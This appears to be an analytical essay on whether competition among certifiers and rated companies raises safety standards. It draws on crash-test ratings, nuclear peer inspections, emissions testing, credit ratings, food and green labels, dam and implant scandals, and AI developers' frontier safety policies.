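A car rated good was hardly safer than one rated acceptable, so most of the benefit came from improving cars in the bottom two grades. If a quarter of cars were rated acceptable and another quarter marginal when the test began, then by these estimates, raising every car to good would reduce driver deaths per frontal crash by about 7%.

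The 12% figure covers all frontal crashes, because federal records don't identify the small overlap ones. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the rating made no difference in other crashes, cars rated good would have to prevent nearly half of all small overlap deaths to produce that figure. This is possible, but a stronger cabin probably helps in other crashes too. Cars rated good may also have had newer designs with better airbags and belts, which would make the test look more effective than it was. IIHS was also evaluating its own programme.

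### Designing for the test

A maker can improve a crash rating by strengthening only the part of the car that the tester hits, and IIHS found that some had done this. Its small overlap test originally hit only the driver's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. Based on these tests, one would have been rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver's-side test, and its door came open.

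Only the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visible differences between their two sides. The others looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers off, but in two of them the structure was pushed in much further on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably used thicker or different metal around the driver, which a buyer could not see.

The lopsided cars are some of the best evidence that the test changed how companies built cars. General progress in engineering or a new federal rule would hardly have led a company to strengthen only the side that IIHS hit, and IIHS was the only organisation running this test at the time. In the older 40% test, the RAV4 protected both sides well. IIHS suggested this was because makers sell the same models in countries where the driver sits on the right and testers hit that side.

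These results are less bad than the worst case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which rewarding one task makes people neglect another. The study found that the passenger's side had improved less than the driver's side, not that it had become weaker. IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if they could do that sooner, since every car has a driver and many have no front passenger.

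More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, so IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017. From the 2018 model year, a car needed at least an acceptable rating on that side to win the top award, Top Safety Pick+ (Jalopnik, *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). None of the first midsize cars to take the new test was rated marginal or poor for structure (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). By 2023, virtually every car was rated good on both sides.

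Carmakers had also put most of their improvements into the front row, where the test dummies sat, so in 2022 IIHS added a dummy behind the driver. In 2025 it required a decent result for that dummy for any award, and the number of winners fell sharply (Autobody News' *Tougher IIHS Criteria Slash 2025 Safety Award Winners*). The 2026 rules were tougher still, but 63 models had qualified by March, up from 48 a year earlier (IIHS, 2026). Hyundai changed the rear belt buckles on its Palisade in November 2025, and only Palisades built after the change earned IIHS's top award.

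IIHS can keep correcting its tests because car crashes are common. Each time carmakers learned to pass a test, IIHS could see from the remaining deaths what to test next. A scorer of AI developers could also make its tests harder, but it would have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from.

### Why carmakers care

Surveys of car dealers suggest that good crash-test ratings help sell some models, according to WardsAuto (2026). Competition can raise safety standards more easily here because safer cars mostly protect the people who buy them and their families.

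The top award for 2026 now also requires a system that is good at avoiding pedestrians, most of whom had no say in which car the driver bought. A buyer may want the award to protect children in the back seat, and get the pedestrian system too. IIHS therefore gives makers a commercial reason to protect people outside the car, even if few buyers would pay for that separately. Insurers also benefit, because they often pay when their customers hit somebody.

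A poor IIHS rating doesn't make a car illegal to sell, but every car must meet the federal standards. NHTSA has also published its own crash ratings since 1978, so IIHS ratings can't explain all of the long decline in deaths among people in cars. The case that IIHS ratings made cars safer is much stronger for small overlap crashes, because IIHS had a test for them and the government did not.

Even there, we don't know how much of the improvement came from rivalry. A carmaker might fix a poor car because a competitor's car was good, or simply because a poor rating looks bad, which would be true even if only one company made cars.

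### Nuclear plants grade each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Companies running other plants realised that another accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, partly because they hoped to avoid stricter regulation.

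The standard history is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). According to a summary by the consultancy StoneTurn (2011), Rees describes an industry whose managers treated nuclear plants much like coal-fired ones before the accident. INPO didn't cooperate with him, but he got its documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that has to release many of its records.

INPO's board consists mainly of chief executives from the companies it inspects, and those companies pay most of its budget of about $110 million a year. This resembles the conflict of interest of certifiers paid by their clients, except that a nuclear company that dislikes its grade can't take its fees to a more lenient inspector. Its insurer expects it to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and every company with a licence to run or build a commercial plant has always been a member. The companies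 could still agree to make INPO lenient, though fear of another accident gives them a reason not to.

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time, a team of about 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each plant every two years. Roughly a third were permanent INPO staff, and the rest were on loan from nuclear companies other than the one under inspection. The inspection included watching the plant's operators deal with simulated emergencies.

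Each plant then received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of plants had a 1, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s.

Rees called INPO's method "management by embarrassment". Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honor that one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

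Like the subcontractors on Boston's B-SAFE sites, the best companies had good reason to help the worst performer. Chief executives sometimes offered to lend staff to a struggling plant. INPO also puts most of its effort into the worst plants. According to INPO's account in NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), it monitors struggling plants more closely and helps them with a recovery plan, while largely leaving the best plants to look after themselves.

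A bad grade also costs a company money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the companies own jointly, charges lower premiums to plants with better grades. The insurer mostly covers a company's own losses, such as damage to the plant and the cost of cleaning it up, and federal law limits what the company would owe its neighbours. The premium therefore reflects only part of the harm an accident could do.

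### When embarrassment was not enough

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected the plant again, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't do enough.

Eventually the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the company to shut the plant. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to reopen it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. After that, other companies took INPO far more seriously. But the process had taken more than three years, and INPO had needed a regulator that could close the plant.

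INPO has sometimes persuaded companies to shut a plant or delay starting one until they had fixed a problem, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO also tells the NRC about serious problems and makes sure it learns of any breach of federal rules, so a company that ignores its peers can expect to hear from the NRC.

The NRC and INPO can both miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Lochbaum (2017) says the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island if the remaining layer had burst. He reports that managers had repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor sooner. The NRC had put the plant in its top category shortly before the discovery, and INPO's inspections hadn't prevented the damage.

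### INPO or the regulator?

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable. In the early 1970s they produced less than half of the electricity they could have produced by running constantly at full power. By 2010 they produced 91%. According to the NRC, unplanned shutdowns fell by almost 90% from their 1985 level, and workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth.

These figures mostly measure common problems, so, like low injury counts in mining, they are poor evidence about the risk of a disaster. The absence of another meltdown is also weak evidence. With roughly 100 reactors running for 45 years, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no meltdowns even if each reactor had a 1 in 5,000 chance of one every year, which would be alarmingly high.

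Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor in the improvement. This is hard to test because every company joined, leaving no similar plants outside INPO for comparison, and because the NRC became much stricter at about the same time. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied how the risk of unplanned outages changed after Three Mile Island. They write that the accident led to redesigned control rooms, more training, more federal inspections and stricter reporting. In the late 1980s, closer federal monitoring led to years-long shutdowns at several plants.

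Some evidence favours regulation more directly. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that a 10% longer regulatory review of a reactor's operating licence was associated with about 4% fewer safety incidents. INPO inspected all these plants, so its existence can't explain the difference. The plants with longer reviews may have differed in other ways, although the result remained after the analysis controlled for many such differences.

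Profit is another possible explanation, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money. When electricity markets opened to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected some problems in this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant without data from 2008 and 2009.

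INPO probably helped, because its inspectors knew how to run a reactor and it could criticise things that no law prohibited. But the evidence doesn't show what it would have achieved without the NRC. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) credits the nuclear industry's self-regulation with raising both the minimum standard and the highest. It also cites the argument that the system lasts only because the companies always face the threat of more regulation.

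### Secret grades

The public never sees INPO's grades. INPO argues that workers and managers speak frankly to its inspectors only because they know the information will stay private. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader fought in court for nine years to get INPO's reports and lost in 1993.

INPO's argument has some force. If a published grade could ruin a plant's reputation, its workers might hide problems from inspectors, much as builders leave injuries out of their logs. But a 1985 review by the industry's own leaders, the Sillin report, recommended publicly naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. The industry rejected that recommendation but accepted all the others. In 1992 the National Research Council also recommended publicly identifying chronic poor performers.

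StoneTurn argues that publishing the findings would make INPO more powerful, and suggests that the companies themselves should release them. It also asks why the public shouldn't see reports that the NRC can already read.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the grades. Anyone can compare a car's crash rating with deaths on the road, but researchers can't find out whether plants with a 1 have fewer serious incidents than plants with a 3. INPO reports that far fewer plants now receive low grades, which could mean that plants are safer or that inspectors are more lenient. Publishing the grades after ten years would let researchers investigate without doing much to discourage frankness today.

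### Companies with little to fight over

INPO is a good example of peer pressure, but a poor example of commercial competition raising safety. When American nuclear companies founded it, most were regional utilities that didn't compete for customers, and the government regulated their prices. As Taylor and Wolak point out, this limited how much they could gain by taking risks. INPO also expects its members not to use what they learn from it for competitive advantage.

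The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling but expected it to be harder to set up. Oil companies were more varied than nuclear ones and might not want competitors to see their technology. They also worried that working together on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. AI developers are closer to the oil companies in these respects, because they compete fiercely and guard their methods. The commission insisted that such a body, in any industry, should add to government oversight, not replace it.

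## What happened where certifiers competed

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses thousands of private garages to carry them out. Drivers can choose which garage tests their car, whereas carmakers can't choose a more lenient crash tester than IIHS. A garage that fails a car may lose the customer, so this market is a good place to check whether competition makes certifiers lenient.

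### Emissions tests in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. New York State fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. Tests brought in little money compared with repairs. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross margin. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

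The researchers counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each one, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. After they allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, each extra garage nearby raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor led to a pass for roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times that effect.

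A higher pass rate doesn't prove that garages were lenient, because they might cluster in places where people look after their cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked whether the effect appeared only where a garage had a reason to cheat and an easy way to do it.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra garage nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Garages open to the public | +0.09 |
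| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | −0.82 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | about 0 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
| Luxury makes | about 0 |

Police forces, universities and utilities run garages for their own vehicles and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise when there were more garages nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages, didn't rise either.

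The most revealing result is that older cars passed more often in neighbourhoods with many garages, but newer cars did not. A computer in the car records faults, and a mechanic can erase the record just before the test. This also resets several indicators, which recover only after the car has been driven for a while. The test allowed two reset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on later cars, so the trick worked much better on older cars. If the neighbourhoods with many garages had better-kept cars, the newer cars there should have passed more often too.

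Leniency explains the overall pattern better than extra repairs do. Honest repairs can reset the same indicators, so some of the effect on older cars may come from extra repairs in places with many garages, but that wouldn't easily explain why luxury cars showed no effect.

However, competition between neighbours accounts for only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, though on an older exhaust test that was easier to manipulate. The newer study probably also understates the effect of competition, because it compares garages facing more competition with garages facing less, rather than with a monopoly. A garage with no rival within two blocks may still have one a mile away.

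Bennett and colleagues' figures support only part of their claim that new garages lead the race to the bottom. New garages did respond more strongly to nearby rivals. But the pass rate at a new garage with no rivals nearby was almost one percentage point lower than at an established one, and each rival within two blocks closed only 0.22 points of that gap. A new garage would need more than four rivals that close to become more lenient than an established one, and few garages had that many.

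Competition seems to have reduced the number of strict garages more than it increased the number of very lenient ones. Among garages with no close rival, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth of garages in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one close rival. The difference at the lenient end was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

All this happened while the state was supervising the garages. In 2010 it made nearly 7,000 checks, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. As in the earlier example of two certifiers, some risk of exposure was evidently not enough to prevent leniency.

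### Bond ratings after Fitch grew

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated most American corporate bonds. A smaller agency, Fitch, then expanded from fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

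Ratings rose where Fitch's market share rose. Where its share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, about one firm in five had a rating one notch higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with its own past and adjusted for its finances, the estimate fell to one firm in nine and was only borderline significant. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in 17. The effect was larger for firms with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

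Ratings also got worse at distinguishing safer firms from riskier ones, which should not have happened if the firms had simply become safer. Where Fitch had a small share, S&P's low-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as its high-rated firms to default within three years. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded was also about a third weaker. Firms' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not become harder to foresee in general.

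Shopping for ratings can't easily explain these results. Moody's and S&P rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays, so a firm can't hide a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think the older agencies had less future profit to protect once Fitch became a serious rival. Competition lowers standards for the same reason in the model by Camanho and colleagues.

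Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding. They also used Fitch's market share, but found no relation between that share and ratings after correcting for unobserved differences between industries that might affect both Fitch's growth and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn had made several checks for such problems, including one that predicted Fitch's growth from its share in 1995. But the rise in ratings was already sensitive to the method in their study, so it is weaker evidence than the New York emissions tests. The drop in accuracy is harder to dismiss, but it relies on the same measure of competition.

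International evidence supports Becker and Milbourn. Hung, Kraft, Wang and Yu studied 26 countries from 1994 to 2019 and found that the big agencies rated companies more strictly where they had more of the market (*How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). A typical difference in market share lowered the rating of about one firm in ten by one notch. They also found that S&P lost market share in Japan after the American regulator officially recognized two local agencies in 2007, and that its ratings of Japanese firms rose relative to its ratings elsewhere in the region.

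Rating agencies with more market power were stricter, so they missed fewer defaults but gave more false warnings. A safety certifier faces the same trade-off, because rejecting every doubtful product keeps out the dangerous ones but also many that are safe. That may be worthwhile when a failure would kill people, but a count of rejections can't show that a certifier is good at its job.

Ratings sometimes get stricter as competition increases. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators reduced the temptation to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn also cite one study in which a second agency's arrival improved the ratings of insurance companies, and another that found benefits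 from competition among stock analysts. Investors indirectly pay for the analysts' forecasts they use and soon find out whether they were right, whereas a bond's issuer pays for its rating, which may not face a real test for ten years.

### Organic food

American organic certifiers used to write their own standards, and some competed to have the strictest. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) gave them all the same rules to apply. Farms still chose and paid their certifier, and many people feared that certifiers would now compete by enforcing the rules less strictly.

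Carter reports little sign of this in *How the United States Regulates Organic Foods Effectively*. Of the 48 US-based certifiers, 20 were government bodies, 11 were non-profits and 17 were businesses. He asked organic farmers how strictly their certifier interpreted the rules, how readily it imposed penalties, whether it let them fix problems first and how much help it gave. The only notable difference among the three types was that businesses gave more help. Certifiers seemed to compete on service instead, for example by offering gluten-free or fair-trade certificates alongside the organic one.

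This is reassuring about the profit motive, but less so about competition. Government certifiers compete for the same farms, so all three types could have become equally lenient. Farmers may also know little about how strict other certifiers are. A better test would be a study like the one in New York, comparing places with many certifiers to places with few.

For *Appraising the administrative burden of USDA organic certification*, Carter, Adams and colleagues (2022) obtained 5,403 notices in which certifiers told American farms and food companies that they had broken the rules. About 85% of the notices dated from 2015, when roughly 27,000 American operations held certificates. That is about one notice for every six operations, so certifiers were not approving everything without complaint.

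In a random sample of 538 notices, however, 73% involved administrative matters such as late renewals, unpaid fees or poor records, while 29% involved organic practice. Only 15 concerned animals' living conditions, and two concerned pasture. Most farms may have followed the rules on living conditions and pasture, or certifiers may have checked paperwork more carefully than farming practices. Carter and colleagues sorted the notices by type of violation, not by certifier, so the data can't show whether certifiers with more rivals were more lenient.

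Cornucopia Institute's *New Report Puts Farmers Back in Charge of Organic Certification* (2019) accuses a handful of the largest organic certifiers of letting factory farms break the rules and squeeze out family farms. Cornucopia campaigns for small farms, so it is hardly neutral. But the Organic Trade Association (2019), which has an interest in defending the organic label, also complained that certifiers applied one of the dairy rules inconsistently and that this cost farmers money.

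The dairy rule let a farm convert an ordinary herd to organic milk production in one year. After that, all its animals had to be under organic management from before birth. A farm whose certifier read the rule loosely could keep adding cheaper, conventionally raised cows. USDA rewrote the rule in 2022. Certifiers can still compete on leniency under a common standard if they can interpret it differently.

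Some sellers also commit outright fraud. Morath (2024), in *Regulating Organic*, mentions a grain seller whom prosecutors charged in January 2023 over a $43 million scheme to sell non-organic grain as organic. Such cases show that dishonest sellers can defeat the system, but they don't show that a certifier was lenient to keep a client. Some importers, brokers and traders didn't need a certificate at the time.

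USDA tightened its rules the same month. *Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), a report by the department's inspector general, explains that more of these traders now have to be certified. The 75 certifiers, which oversee more than 45,000 farms and businesses worldwide, must also compare how much organic produce a business buys or grows with how much it sells. That makes it harder to sell ordinary grain as organic. Certifiers must make surprise visits to at least 5% of their clients each year. If a certifier chose those clients at random and did only the minimum, a farm would get a surprise visit about once every 20 years.

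Carter gives much of the credit for the system to USDA's oversight of certifiers, which improved after an early audit criticised it. USDA's *Oversight Update* confirms that the department can act against certifiers that don't meet its requirements. Carter also argues that certifiers want to protect the label because their business depends on it. But this incentive is limited, because a lenient certifier keeps all the extra fees it earns and bears only part of the damage to the label, which all 75 certifiers share.

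### Kosher food

Kosher certifiers in the United States mostly put their own symbols on packages, so a mistake can do more damage to the reputation of the agency that made it. The legal scholar Timothy Lytton argues in his 2013 book *Kosher* that rivalry between agencies has helped make the system reliable.

Competition among kosher certifiers didn't always raise standards. In the early 20th century, butchers often paid the rabbis who supervised them, supervisors undercut one another, and fraud was common. New York officials estimated in 1925 that about 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. Hundreds of agencies now certify kosher food, but five large ones certify most industrially produced kosher products.

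In Lytton's account, some of the improvement came from customers. Observant Jews care a lot about whether food is really kosher, and news of a mistake spreads quickly through their communities. They are a small minority of the people who buy kosher food, but agencies and food companies know that they pay attention.

The agencies also depend on one another. Suppose a biscuit contains 20 ingredients, each certified by a different agency, and each certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong. Then there is an 18% chance that at least one ingredient isn't kosher. The agency that certifies the biscuit therefore has to know how careful the others are. This gives rival agencies a reason to look for each other's mistakes, and they have the expertise to find them. An agency can refuse ingredients certified by one it doesn't trust, and an ingredient maker gains little from a lenient certificate if biscuit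 companies can't use its product.

Lytton relies on history and interviews and doesn't count mistakes, so he is better at explaining how rivalry could make certifiers careful than at measuring how careful they are. The system has failed at times. In 2006, customers in Monsey, New York, learned that a local butcher with rabbinical approval had been selling non-kosher chicken as kosher. He sold to families, not to food manufacturers, so no other agency needed to rely on his certificate.

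### Who wants a strict certifier?

| | Who loses from a wrong approval | Who is likely to notice | Whose reputation suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | People who breathe the air | State inspectors | The garage's, but customers may not mind |
| Corporate bond ratings | Investors | Investors, perhaps years later | The agency's |
| Organic certificates | Shoppers and honest farmers | USDA and other businesses | Mostly the shared label's |
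| Kosher certificates | Observant customers | Other agencies | The agency's |

Organic certification seems to have held up better than emissions testing. A common legal standard can't be the main reason, since New York's garages had one too. Drivers wanted to pass, and nobody they dealt with cared whether the garage was strict. Farmers also want to pass, but their certificates are worth money only while shoppers trust them.

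Kosher certification has the best combination of incentives, because a careless agency loses business both from customers and from manufacturers that need its approvals to be reliable. Very few other certificates have both incentives. In particular, a company seldom has to make its product from ingredients that its certifier's rivals have approved.

### Green labels

Buyers of environmentally friendly products also want the certificate to be true, but they can rarely check it. A shopper can't tell from the taste of tuna whether it was caught sustainably. *Green Gatekeepers* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2024) compiled data on 456 bodies that certify environmental claims or set the standards for them, across 25 industries. Many did not disclose the standards they followed.

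Enriques and colleagues argue that these certifiers have less to fear from a bad reputation than financial auditors do. An investor who trusts false accounts can lose a lot of money, whereas someone who buys a shirt falsely labelled "carbon neutral" still has a usable shirt. Buyers also have a reason not to look too closely, because the label lets them feel virtuous. Even a suspicious buyer may not understand the science, and the campaigners, scientists and journalists who might expose a bad certificate are often less effective than their counterparts in finance.

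The survey measured certifiers' openness, not their accuracy, and a secretive certifier could still be careful. But in Lerner and Tirole's model, firms choose tough certifiers because buyers have some idea how tough each one is. A firm therefore gains little by meeting a demanding standard if the certifier doesn't publish it.

Changing Markets Foundation's *The false promise of certification* (2018) describes "label shopping" in the fishing, palm oil and textile industries. The foundation, a campaign group, wants to abolish most of the labels in these industries. One of the report's main examples is the Better Cotton Initiative, which allows toxic chemicals and genetically modified seeds. The initiative grew very quickly, and the foundation says this came at the expense of organic cotton because many organic farmers switched to the initiative.

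In Fischer and Lyon's model of rival labels, a weak label draws some producers away from a strict one but also attracts producers who would otherwise have met no standard, and the two effects can cancel out. To judge Better Cotton, we would need to know how many of its farmers had previously grown organic cotton, how many had followed no standard, and how much each group changed its practices.

The palm oil industry shows how labels can improve the best producers without changing the worst. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, whose label covered about 19% of world production, responded to criticism by adding an optional stricter grade. The first 2,000 tonnes of this oil reached the market in 2018. Producers that didn't want the stricter grade could carry on as before. Indonesia's compulsory label covered producers that might never have volunteered, but according to the foundation it required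 little more than compliance with weak national laws.

A certifier can also become lenient because it wants to grow. The Marine Stewardship Council, which runs a label for sustainable fish, aimed to raise its share of the world's wild catch from 12% to 20% by 2020. According to the foundation, critics accuse the council of compromising its standards to keep up with demand from Wal-Mart and other retailers, because there were too few truly sustainable fisheries to meet it. OSHA's targets for recruiting workplaces to its Voluntary Protection Programs created a similar temptation to be lenient, although OSHA had no competitor.

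### A dam in Brazil

Major scandals can reveal how certification failed, because prosecutors and courts can obtain emails and inspection records that researchers never see. But scandals are poor evidence of how often certification fails. If a certifier has issued 10,000 certificates and one ends in disaster, the other 9,999 could all be sound, or hundreds could be worthless without anyone knowing. A scandal also can't show that competition caused the failure unless we know what the certifier would have done without rivals.

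In January 2019, a dam holding back waste from a mine owned by the company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable the year before.

Engineers measure a dam's stability by its safety factor, which is its strength divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1, the dam is about to fail. State prosecutors alleged in criminal charges in 2020 that a consultancy called Potamos had calculated a factor of only 1.06 for the kind of sudden collapse that later happened. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The prosecutors say that Vale then replaced Potamos with TÜV SÜD, which calculated 1.09 and certified the dam anyway. In an internal email, one of TÜV SÜD's engineers worried that Vale would press them to sign. Both companies have contested the charges.

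If the prosecutors are right, this was a clear case of certifier shopping. Vale could replace Potamos only because another firm was willing to do the work. But TÜV SÜD also had other contracts with Vale, and even a certifier with no rivals would be reluctant to anger a client that provided so much of its income. The Gujarat trial dealt with both problems by assigning auditors to factories and paying them from a central fund, which made the auditors more honest.

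### PIP and Europe's new rules

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. Before PIP could sell them in the European Union, a certifier had to approve its quality system. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a different company from TÜV SÜD.

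According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits, and the fraud came to light only when French government inspectors went to the factory in 2010. A French court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

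The Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or look at business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that something might be wrong. A certifier could therefore follow the rules and still miss a fraud that checking the silicone invoices might have revealed. French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent.

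This case is much weaker evidence of certifier shopping than the Brazilian one. PIP stayed with TÜV Rheinland for more than a decade, and a monopoly certifier that announced its visits could have made the same mistake. But makers of medical devices could choose from dozens of certifiers, and a certifier that insisted on surprise visits might have lost clients. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as sellers of an artificial hip with a dangerous design and found a certifier prepared to approve it.

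The EU responded by supervising certifiers more closely. From 2013, experts from other countries joined national authorities when they assessed a certifier. A regulation passed in 2017, which came into full effect in 2021, went further:

- Certifiers have to make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products.
- A manufacturer can't apply to two certifiers at once for the same approval.
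- It has to reveal any earlier application that a certifier rejected or that it withdrew before a decision.

Surprise visits address the failure at PIP, and the other two rules make it harder to shop for a lenient certifier. With a similar rule for dams in Brazil, the next certifier and the regulator might have learned immediately why Potamos had refused to approve this dam.

Far fewer certifiers qualified under the new rules than under the old ones, and those that did could not keep up with the work. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to get new certificates, partly because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices. A certifier with a long waiting list has little reason to fear losing a client by being strict, but patients may wait longer for devices that are safe.

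## AI developers' safety policies and published scores

Frontier AI developers write their own safety policies, so they do not choose among certifiers. Anthropic published the first of these policies partly in the hope that rivals would introduce their own, so if competition raises standards in AI, the effect should be visible in them.

### How the policies spread

Rivals did follow, at very different speeds.

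| Developer | First frontier safety policy | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 |

Anthropic counts OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies as a success for the race to the top. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It looks a lot like imitation, since it has the same basic design as Anthropic's policy and no law required it. But the British government had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, so OpenAI might have published something similar anyway.

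Summits explain the later policies better than rivalry does. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish a policy before the next one, in Paris in February 2025, and four more companies joined them later. Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the deadline. By March 2025, twelve companies had policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A year later, GovAI still counted twelve. If rivalry had been the main force, the number should have kept growing after the deadline.

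Eight of the twenty companies that made the promise hadn't kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no policy, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), and says IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, were not among the twenty.

Laws do not explain why safety policies first spread among AI developers, because they came later. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed, so they left both the content of the frameworks and the checking to the companies. The early policies may have had their greatest effect on these laws, by giving legislators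 a model to impose on companies that would never have volunteered. The resulting minimum standard is low, because a company can meet much of it with a weak policy of its own.

Adopting a safety policy is also much easier than writing a good one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies and found a median of about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score 54%. If companies were really competing on these policies, copying a rival's better practices would be the easiest way to move up, but most companies had not copied most of them.

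In May 2025 Anthropic began using stricter protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, including classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is its report that some other companies have since installed similar filters. A race to the top is hardest to achieve with safeguards like these, because they mostly protect people other than the buyer. But Anthropic doesn't name the companies, and they may have acted on their own assessments of the risk.

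### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic said in a footnote to its first safety policy that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, according to GovAI, Anthropic greatly broadened this exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

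OpenAI published a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, subject to four conditions:

- It must first confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must announce the adjustment publicly.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
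- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause at the time, and also that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

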